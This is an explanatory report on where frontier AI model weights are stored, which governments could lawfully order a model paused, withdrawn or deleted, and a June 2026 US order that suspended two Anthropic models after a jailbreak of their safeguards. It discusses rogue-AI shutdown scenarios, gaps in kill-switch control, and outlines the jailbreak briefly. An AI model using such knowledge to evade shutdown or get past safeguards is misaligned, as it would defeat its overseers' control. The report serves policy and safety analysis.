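# Where frontier AI model weights are kept, and which governments could lawfully order a model shut down

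## What a shutdown order can ask for, and what gives a government power to make one

A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is stored as a set of files. The files contain the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to what a person types. A company produces these numbers through training. For weeks or months, thousands of specialized chips run text and other data through the model, and software adjusts the numbers after each pass to improve the model's predictions. The numbers stay fixed after training ends, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Anyone with access to the files can also copy them like any other file. At two bytes per number, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized disk.

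A model can be difficult to shut down because it may be running in many buildings owned by different companies in several countries, and any one country's officials have authority over only some of them. In June 2026, a United States order nonetheless took two Anthropic models offline worldwide. Whether another government could lawfully do the same depends on what it orders and on how the model, or the company behind it, is connected to that government's country.

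### From a question to a server

Suppose a person in country C types a question into a chat app made by a company from country A. The company's software checks the person's account and sends the question to a data center with spare capacity, say in country B. A group of chips there already holds a copy of the model's weights in memory. The chips convert the question into numbers, run those numbers through the weights, and produce an answer a fragment of a word at a time. Engineers call this process of running a trained model inference. The answer goes back to the person in C, but the weights stay on the server in B. This arrangement is called a hosted service, and it allows a developer (the company that trained the model and holds the rights to it) to cut users off.

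Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, calls these "widely available model weights." Once many people have downloaded the files, the developer cannot recall them, so an order to the developer achieves much less.

Even with a hosted service, the developer may not own the building in B. It often rents space on the servers of a cloud host, such as Amazon or Microsoft, which gives both companies some control over the same copy. There will also be other copies in other data centers and in backups, including versions that someone has trained further for a special purpose. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that developers can easily move models across borders, while the legality of training or running them may differ between countries.

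The choice of country B may be deliberate, though. Cloud companies already sell controls that keep inference inside a chosen region. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI when it runs, rates these controls as deployable now and finds versions of them at Amazon, Google and OpenAI. A company that can guarantee that a bank's data stays in one region has at least some of the tools it would need to obey an order that applies only to that region.

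### Four kinds of order

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that proposals for a "kill switch" leave unclear who would use it, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The term covers at least four different demands, though politicians tend to speak as if there were only one thing to switch off.

| Order | What stops | What stays intact |
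|---|---|---|
| Pause | The model stops running or answering | Every copy of the weights, ready to restart |
| Withdrawal | People in one market lose access | The weights, the servers, and service everywhere else |
| Deletion | The weights cease to exist, backups included | The training data, the code and the staff's know-how |
| Cutting power or network | One building goes dark or drops off the internet | Weights on the disks, and copies in other buildings |

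A pause can be partial or complete. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from two members of the US House of Representatives, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Throttling means slowing a system or limiting its use, which might be enough if only one activity is dangerous and hospitals rely on the system for others. Any pause leaves the model's files in place, so someone can still restart the model or steal the files.

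Withdrawal is the mildest of the four for the developer and the easiest for users to get around. A service usually works out where its users are from their internet addresses, and a virtual private network can defeat that by routing traffic through another country. Even withdrawal from every market would not amount to a pause, because the developer could still run the model for its own engineers.

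Deleting a model's weights is permanent if the order reaches every copy. But a developer that still has its data, code and chips could train a similar model, at great expense.

Cutting the electricity is the crudest option but not the most reliable, because data centers have generators and batteries to keep them running through a power failure. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, point to two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. They conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power quickly. Cutting the network stops all communication between the chips and the outside, but the chips keep computing. Both measures also affect every other customer in the building. Officials can target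 anything from a single chip to a whole site, and Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, warn that the broader the action, the more collateral damage it may do.

### Territory, nationality and effects

International law uses the word jurisdiction for a state's authority over people, things and conduct. For a model, three connections matter most.

Country B's power comes from territory, the oldest and simplest basis for jurisdiction. The server is in B, which makes B the host state, so its laws apply to the staff inside and to the building and machine, whoever owns them.

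Country A is the home state. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own nationals, including corporations, even when they act abroad. If the developer comes from A and the cloud host from a fourth country, there are two home states, each with a claim to regulate a different company. *Beyond Training* also lists the chip maker's nationality as a tie, but the chip maker's government can delay new deliveries much more easily than it can stop chips already installed.

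How far a government can reach through the nationality of its companies depends partly on who runs the world's data centers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value, and 56% of the value among projects with reported AI uses. The figures are rough because investment stands in for computing capacity, the data collection ended in late 2024, and more than half of the projects had no identified operator. Still, a country that builds data centers at home to escape foreign control gives the US government some power over them if it has an American company run them.

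Country C, where the user sits, has neither the server nor the company. It is the market state, and its claim rests on what happens to people there. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Fourth)*, an influential but unofficial summary of US foreign relations law, recognizes a state's power to make law about conduct with "a substantial effect within its territory" (as reproduced by H2O, a publisher of open legal casebooks). Under a narrower version, the targeting test, the company must have aimed its service at the country on purpose. Legislators in California, which is a US state and not a country, already write AI laws this way. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the state's AI laws depend on where users are, not where a company is registered, so a firm in London or Tokyo serving Californians must comply. One of these laws, SB 942, covers AI systems that are publicly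 accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users.

Under the *Restatement*, a state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, regrets that the drafters did not define the phrase further. Ryngaert argues that some territorial links are too weak to count, and doubts that merely using an American bank account to clear a dollar payment is enough. The closest equivalent for an AI model might be a country whose cables carry the question from C to B, but which has no user, server or company involved.

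### Making a rule and enforcing it

All three countries can therefore make rules about the same server. Lawyers call this power jurisdiction to prescribe. It is separate from the power to compel people to obey, called jurisdiction to enforce, and the power to decide cases in court, called jurisdiction to adjudicate. The standard authority for separating the first two is a court case about a shipping accident.

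On August 2, 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey needed specific permission under international law to prosecute a Frenchman for what he had done on a French ship, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute him as long as international law did not prohibit it.

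The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice (the forerunner of the International Court of Justice), which sided with Turkey in 1927. In its *Lotus* judgment, the Court held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to people, property and acts abroad, except where a specific rule forbids it. But no state may use its power "in any form" on another state's soil unless a treaty or custom allows it. Turkey could apply its law to Demons, a French officer on the open sea, because the deaths occurred on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory. Its police could arrest him only because he had come to Constantinople.

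A century later, the limit on enforcement has held up better than the freedom to make rules. Shurson's *Investigative Jurisdiction* (2025) still quotes the classic statement of that limit, but describes a requirement of genuine connection that has since come to qualify the freedom. Experts outside the West also recognize the division between the two powers. In GCSP's *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (2024), a working group of European and Chinese experts stressed the need for clarity about both.

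Computers make it harder to tell whether one country has exercised power in another. If a regulator in country A orders the company's headquarters to stop the model, an engineer in A can shut it down on chips in country B without any official crossing a border. The closest existing practice concerns orders to hand over data. Belgian prosecutors demanded user records from Yahoo!, an American company with customers in Belgium. Belgium's highest court upheld the demand, partly because no Belgian official had to act abroad and the company was to deliver the data in Belgium. Shurson agrees with the dominant view that such an order is an act of enforcement, since it is backed by penalties, but argues that international law should allow it within limits.

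Much of that argument may not carry over to a shutdown. Shurson's case depends partly on the demand being small. An employee copies some data and sends it off, and the original stays where it was. A shutdown order would leave machines in B idle and might cut businesses there off from a service they were using, so B's government would have much more reason to object.

Even a government with a good connection under international law needs a domestic statute that gives an official the power to issue the order, and courts often read such statutes narrowly. Ryngaert explains that American courts presume a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. If Congress is clear enough, the statute binds American courts even where it breaches international law.

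### One server, three governments

The government of B can send police with a warrant to seal the room that holds the server or take the machines away, and it needs nobody's consent. It cannot send police into other countries, so if the company has copies of the model there, its software may route the question from C to one of those copies.

A's government can order the company to stop the model everywhere, and if the company refuses, A can fine it, seize its assets in A or prosecute its directors there. This power potentially has the widest reach of the three, because one command from headquarters may stop every copy the company controls. But it depends on staff obeying that command. If staff in B ignore headquarters, A's agents have no right to enter the building, and A must ask B for help.

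C can forbid the company to offer the model to people in C, fine it, and seize any money or property it keeps there. It will struggle to enforce broader orders. In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Australia's online safety regulator wanted X to hide, worldwide, 65 posts showing the stabbing of a bishop. X had agreed to block them for Australian internet addresses, but Australians with virtual private networks could still see them. Justice Kennett accepted that only worldwide removal would fully keep the posts from people in Australia, but refused to extend a temporary order requiring it. The judge reasoned that such an order would govern a foreign company's conduct in the United States and "every country where its servers are located". Experts on American law for both sides agreed that no US court would enforce it. The ruling came at an early stage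 and depended on the words "all reasonable steps" in one Australian statute. A country's own courts might rule differently under a statute that clearly claimed worldwide power, but US courts would still not enforce the order.

International law allows several states to have valid claims over the same thing at once and, as Shurson points out, has no rule for ranking them. Richardson and colleagues add that a state can have a claim to a data center without controlling it, because control depends on enforcement power, existing agreements between states and whether the company cooperates.

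Finding out who could stop a particular model therefore requires answering five questions in order. Where are the copies? Does the developer, a cloud host or someone else control each one? Which governments have jurisdiction over those people and companies, and does any statute authorize those governments to issue the order? Does anything block the order, such as an immunity that protects the servers or another country's law that forbids compliance? If not, can anyone carry it out and check that the model has stopped?

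## Finding the copies: where weights are stored and who holds them

An official who wants to stop a model needs a list of its copies, which developers do not publish. An outsider can still reconstruct much of it. Cloud companies' manuals are the best guide to which company runs a copy and roughly where in the world it runs, while building permits and satellite photographs reveal the data centers. However, hardly any public information links a particular model's weights to a particular building.

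### What belongs on the list

Products with different names can run on the same model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and the two "share the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but differ in their safeguards. Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI cybersecurity service, provides access to the GPT-5.6 Sol model with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, according to Amazon (2026). An order to stop one product may therefore leave much the same weights running under another name.

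Engineers can identify exact copies of a file by their hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single weight out of a trillion gives a completely different hash, and a cloud company may convert a model's files to suit its own chips. A search by hash would therefore miss some working copies, so the developer's records of where it sent the files are more useful.

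For a closed model (one whose weights the developer has not released), the list could have seven kinds of entry, and releasing the weights adds an eighth.

| Kind of copy | Who holds the files | Who can switch it off | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Developer, often on rented storage | Nothing is running; the developer can delete them | Everything |
| Master copy | Developer | Nothing is running; the developer can delete it | Everything |
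| Serving copies the developer runs | Developer, usually in a cloud company's building | Developer, or the building's owner | Everything |
| Serving copies a cloud host runs for resale | Cloud host | Cloud host | Usage data for some models, but not the servers |
| Copies on isolated government networks | The agency or its contractor | Whoever runs the network | Little or nothing |
| Backups | Whoever made them | Nothing is running; the holder can delete them | Only its own |
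| Fine-tuned versions | Cloud host or customer | Cloud host or customer | Depends on the contract |
| Released weights | Anyone who downloaded them | Each holder separately | At most, download counts |

Checkpoints are easy to overlook. A training run lasts weeks and chips often fail, so the software regularly saves the model's state to let engineers restart from the last save. Each checkpoint contains a full set of weights, and one from the final days may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Checkpoints take up more space than the finished weights because common training methods also keep two running averages for every weight. At four bytes for each of the three numbers, a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up 12 terabytes. Someone who only wants to run the model can delete the averages.

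After training, the developer keeps a finished set of weights as the master copy and sends duplicates to the servers that run the model for users. The developer has security reasons to limit the number of duplicates. But cloud storage services commonly keep every file in several buildings so that a fire in one does not destroy it, so even a single master copy may be stored in more than one location.

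### File size and transfer time

Many companies serve their models at one byte per weight instead of two, because the files take less memory and the answers are nearly as good. A trillion weights then take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A 10-gigabit network link carries ten billion bits a second, so it can transfer the file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. The two-byte version takes about 27 minutes. A 100-gigabit link, which is common between large data centers, would move the smaller file in 80 seconds, and a 100-megabit home connection would take about 22 hours. Real transfers are somewhat slower.

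An inventory of copies is accurate only at the moment someone makes it. If officials in one country take a morning to obtain a warrant, a developer could copy the model to a dozen other countries before they arrive.

The receiving building does need enough suitable chips, but far fewer than the building that trained the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a fragment of a word) of training text. A trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens give

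6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 9,500 years, so the developer needs roughly 35,000 of them working together to finish in 100 days.

Producing an answer takes only about two operations per weight for each token, and the number of chips needed depends mostly on memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 13 of them can hold the one-terabyte model. Two standard eight-chip servers would hold it and leave some memory for the conversation. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic for both training and answering, but all the weights still have to be in memory.

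Far more buildings can therefore run a model than could have trained it, and Colgan and colleagues point out that they tend to be smaller and harder to spot. Serving all of a company's users, however, takes many copies of a model. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing that year to answer users. If all of that half ran trillion-weight models on 16 chips each, it could run about 54,000 copies at once. The real number is unknown because OpenAI runs models of several sizes, but an inventory of every running copy would be too long to be practical. It makes more sense to count groups of servers that one operator can stop with one command.

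### Who runs the copies in the cloud

Cloud companies resell models to businesses that want AI under the same bill and security controls as the rest of their computing. Amazon's cloud business is AWS, which resells models through a service called Bedrock, and Microsoft's is Azure. Anthropic alone has six such arrangements across three clouds, which it describes in *Claude Platform on AWS*, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* and *Claude on Google Cloud*. Microsoft and Amazon explain how they host OpenAI's models.

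| Service | Whose infrastructure | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon |
| Claude on Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon, with exceptions for older accounts | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Google | Anthropic |
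| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | "Anthropic infrastructure" | Anthropic |

Two customers who use the same Claude model through Amazon may depend on different companies. Anthropic runs its Claude Platform on AWS, and keeps that platform's servers separate from those for Bedrock and those for its own direct service. An order to Amazon to stop running Claude on Bedrock would not stop the other two services.

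Machines described as "Anthropic infrastructure" may belong to another company. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Foundry offers Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos families, only on Anthropic's infrastructure, so a customer who buys Fable 5.2 from Microsoft is sending questions to servers that Microsoft may not own.

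According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS sets up a dedicated account for each developer's models on Bedrock, and the developer cannot access it. AWS requires customers of certain models to let it share their data with the developer, so a developer may be able to see how people use a copy it cannot access. Developers see less of how other models are used. Customers can use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock without agreeing to share data with OpenAI, and Microsoft keeps the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure separate from any service OpenAI operates.

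The developer still has influence through its contracts. When a US order applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended both for all users. On June 30 it announced that Fable 5 would return to its own services the next day and to AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible." The staggered return suggests the clouds had to take their own steps. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether it could itself switch off the copies that Amazon and Google ran or had to ask them to do it.

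Retirement dates are better evidence of a host's independence. On Foundry, Claude models retire on Anthropic's schedule, but Google sets its own dates for the copies it manages. Google's list still includes Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, all marked as deprecated, meaning due for retirement. None of the three is on the list for the platform Anthropic runs on AWS. To stop one of these older models completely, a government would have to ensure that its order applied to Google.

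The number of hosts can also grow quickly, so an inventory of them can be out of date within months. For years Microsoft was the only cloud company that could resell OpenAI's models. It gave up its exclusivity in April 2026, and Amazon announced a preview of OpenAI models on Bedrock the next day, The Next Web reported. By September 8, Amazon had made GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, generally available to businesses, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

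### From a cloud region to a country

Cloud companies divide their data centers into regions, each a group of buildings around one city or in one part of a country. The promises they make about regions to customers with strict privacy rules are some of the best public evidence of where weights are. AWS promises in an undated post, *Data Protection and Responsible use of Amazon Bedrock in Switzerland*, that traffic to Bedrock in its Zurich region never leaves that region. A model's weights must be on the machines that run it, so any model AWS sold on those terms had a copy in Switzerland, where Swiss police could in principle reach it. Newer models may come with different terms.

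Google sells the Claude models it manages through three kinds of endpoint, the internet addresses to which customers' software sends requests. A regional endpoint handles requests only in the region the customer names. A multi-region endpoint keeps them within either the United States or the European Union, and a global endpoint sends them anywhere with spare capacity. Regional and multi-region endpoints cost 10% more than the global one. Google Cloud warns customers with location requirements against the global endpoint because its users cannot control or know which region will handle a request.

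Regional endpoints serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. For newer models, a European customer can choose the EU but not a particular country within it. A Belgian regulator could infer from Google's documentation that a copy of one of these newer models is somewhere in the EU, but would have to ask Google whether any copy is in Belgium.

Such promises are also less common than they might seem. Microsoft Foundry offers a US-only option for Claude models hosted on Azure, but only global deployment for those hosted on Anthropic's infrastructure. On the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic lets customers set the geography for each request. AWS warned in mid-2026 that a request without that setting might go to Anthropic's "primary cloud", which could be outside AWS.

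### Private, government and licensed copies

Customers can fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. AWS does this on a private copy for each customer, and Microsoft lets only the customer who fine-tuned a model use it. According to AWS's technical documentation, customers can also encrypt a custom model on Bedrock with a key they manage. A customer could then shut off its own model by disabling the key, which would in time make the files unreadable.

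Some fine-tunes are only partial copies. A popular shortcut leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small file of adjustments, often less than a hundredth of the size, which works only with the original. Stopping the original therefore stops these versions too. Full fine-tunes run without the original, so the inventory needs to list them separately.

Government copies are harder to trace. Anthropic directs customers who need the US government security levels FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5 to Bedrock, which Amazon operates. The most sensitive agencies use air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. A developer cannot see a copy on such a network or send it a command, so only the people who run the network can shut that copy down. The number and location of copies on classified networks are generally secret.

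Private licensing can leave a developer just as powerless. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's unreleased weights, fine-tunes them for commercial hacking work and runs the result on rented space in a shared data center. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the new system or the hardware. If the system starts hacking hospitals, the developer cannot shut it down. It is not publicly known how often developers license weights on such terms, but an official could at least ask for the contracts.

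### Which buildings are known

Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public record of large AI data centers. Its researchers start from news reports, company announcements and satellite images, and look for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and large cooling equipment. Cooling equipment is especially useful for estimating capacity because nearly all the power that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document.

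The five largest sites by power are all in the United States. The fifth is Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, at 636 megawatts. Epoch AI also estimates the computing power of sites in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips needed to match a site's performance. The list below covers the top four, one Chinese site and two future American sites. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, and Cursor makes programming tools.

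| Site | Owner of the chips | Known users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Operating, 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Operating, 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Operating, 824 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | Operating, 676 MW |
| Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | Alibaba | 66,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 |
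| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | Under construction; 5.1 million H100-equivalents projected for late 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | 3.7 million H100-equivalents projected for 2028 |

Colossus 2 would complicate an order against Anthropic because some of Anthropic's computing, and so quite possibly some of its weights, is in that building, which belongs to a competitor. Even when it is known who uses a site like Colossus 2, it may not be known which weights are stored there. A developer might use the site to train its next model, run experiments or answer customers, and each use puts different weights on the disks.

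Many announced data centers don't hold any model weights yet. Stargate is a $500 billion data center project involving OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that only one of the project's seven US sites, Abilene, was operating, at an estimated 0.3 gigawatts. The other six were under construction. The New Mexico site was still being built in September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, and no model can be seized there until it has servers.

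Published accounts likewise support listing Stargate UAE, the best-known project in the Gulf, as a possible future host of model weights but not as a current one. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a one-gigawatt data center near Abu Dhabi, the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). By September 2026 the UAE was replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026). In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still expected to operate in 2026. G42, the Abu Dhabi company leading the project, plans one gigawatt there. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test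 yet* (Zanon, 2026) also described the campus as planned, and estimated that it would eventually use up to a quarter as much power as the country currently does.

Elsewhere in Asia, Epoch AI lists two AI data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor, at Nusajaya and Kempas, both run by DayOne. They hold or will hold AI chips, but that alone is weak evidence of frontier weights. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers. Other companies use it for advertising, recommendations, smaller models and other purposes.

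In Europe, promises to run models in a particular region, such as Zurich, establish that models run there but do not include a building's address. Google is hard to map because it owns an enormous number of chips and divides them among its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI estimates that the lab's share at the end of 2025 was between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

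### What companies do not have to disclose

These lists have large gaps. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Epoch warns in its *Methodology* that small data centers, under 100 megawatts each, could add up to a significant amount of capacity, and a single copy of a model could run in one of them. Epoch sometimes cannot tell who uses even a site it has analyzed thoroughly, because rental deals between developers and cloud companies are often secret.

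Existing law requires some facts about data center buildings to be disclosed. In the United States, backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit. The application may give the address, the owner, the number of generators and a floor plan. But local governments differ in what they publish, and rules abroad differ even more.

No general law in the United States or the European Union appears to require developers to publish where their weights are stored. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document facts such as a model's size and training computation, and to give them to regulators on request. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft. A company can comply with both laws without listing any servers. A regulator or court with the right powers could still demand a list privately.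 It would do best to ask both the developer and its cloud hosts, since neither has complete information.

### Why no one can recall released weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a license that lets anyone copy, change and sell them. R1 has 671 billion weights at about one byte each, so a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer the whole model in about nine minutes. Each person who downloads it gets a complete copy that works without DeepSeek's servers or permission.

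AWS gives its customers several ways to run R1 or smaller models derived from it. A company can use AWS's controls to block its employees from using DeepSeek models in Bedrock and SageMaker, another Amazon AI service. Those controls do not cover versions that a customer imports or runs directly on a rented AWS server. AWS could shut down the server, but it would first have to know that DeepSeek's weights were on it, and it may not be able to distinguish them from any other large file.

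DeepSeek could take down its R1 download page, and a government could order websites and cloud companies in its territory to remove the files, which would make the model harder for newcomers to find. Neither step would erase copies people have already downloaded. DeepSeek has no complete record of those copies, because people can pass them on without telling it and the weights contain no mechanism for contacting the company. To delete every copy, someone would have to find each holder, and the deletion order would have to reach them in whatever country they are in.

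## The June 2026 United States order that took two models offline worldwide

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreigners' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By that night Anthropic was withdrawing both from customers everywhere, Americans included. It was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The letter did not order a shutdown, and lawyers dispute whether the department had the power to send it.

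### Three days from release to withdrawal

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations it trusts to use the model to find and fix security holes in software.

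Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. Until further notice, Anthropic would need a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance.

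In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States. The restriction therefore applied to a Canadian in Toronto, a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle, and some of Anthropic's researchers. It did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans in the United States.

Anthropic later explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States. Greenberg Traurig points out that many requests also come from coding tools and automated agents inside other companies. Anthropic may know which company pays for such a tool without knowing who is using it. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its other Claude models running.

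As a result, Anthropic withdrew both models from every market at once. Lutnick's restriction did not require the company to delete the weights, and its American engineers could lawfully have kept using both models. A future order of this kind might have a narrower effect, because Anthropic may now collect users' citizenship and nationality. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the company had since changed its privacy policy to say so.

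### What the cloud hosts did

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but Amazon ran the copies of Fable 5 on Bedrock. AWS told customers in a notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models "for all users in all regions", according to the copy in the outage tracker IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). So at least on Bedrock, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to cut off access, and Amazon agreed.

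A second tracker, Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), timed the notice at 9:26 pm Eastern Time, about four hours after the letter. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). If both reports are right, Amazon's copies may have stayed available past the deadline.

Some of those copies were probably outside the United States. Classmethod, a Japanese company that helps businesses use AWS, queried Bedrock on June 10 and found Fable 5 active in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. On July 1, after the models returned, Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it in Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo, but no longer in Stockholm. These results are good evidence of where the weights were, but not proof,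 because Bedrock can pass a request from one region to another.

On June 12, Microsoft's programming site GitHub suspended Fable 5 in its coding assistant, Copilot. The suspension applied "across all GitHub Copilot experiences" (GitHub, 2026). On Microsoft's Foundry, Fable and Mythos run on Anthropic's infrastructure, so Anthropic could probably cut them off itself. Other Claude models were unaffected. On June 29, with Fable 5 still offline, Microsoft made Claude in Foundry generally available, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

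The suspension at Google is the least documented of the three. Google began offering Fable 5 to its cloud customers on June 9 (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Claude Fable 5*), but it seems to have published no notice of the suspension. Anthropic promised on June 30 to restore Fable 5 on Google's cloud, which is the evidence that Google's copies had stopped serving customers. Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have published a list of the regions affected.

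### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, a jailbreak that defeated all of Fable's safeguards would give the public something close to Mythos. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how extensively this jailbreak bypassed the safeguards.

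David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the government's case most fully. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the company refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or pull the model. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, this account held that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that the government used export controls as a last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety. Lutnick's letter described the danger as military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models.

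In July, House members questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group elsewhere in the department.

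In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the night of the order, Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor flaws, which were simple and already known. On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

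By then Anthropic had given the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic also explained that it had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a minor bypass would give access only to routine security work. It said Amazon had found a bypass of this kind.

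This comparison is the best public evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was, though it comes from the company with the most to lose. It also doesn't show whether someone could have extended the technique to get more dangerous help. Anthropic said thousands of hours of testing before release had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but it expected people to find some eventually. An official who thought the underlying model dangerous enough might not want to wait until they did. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts nonetheless signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

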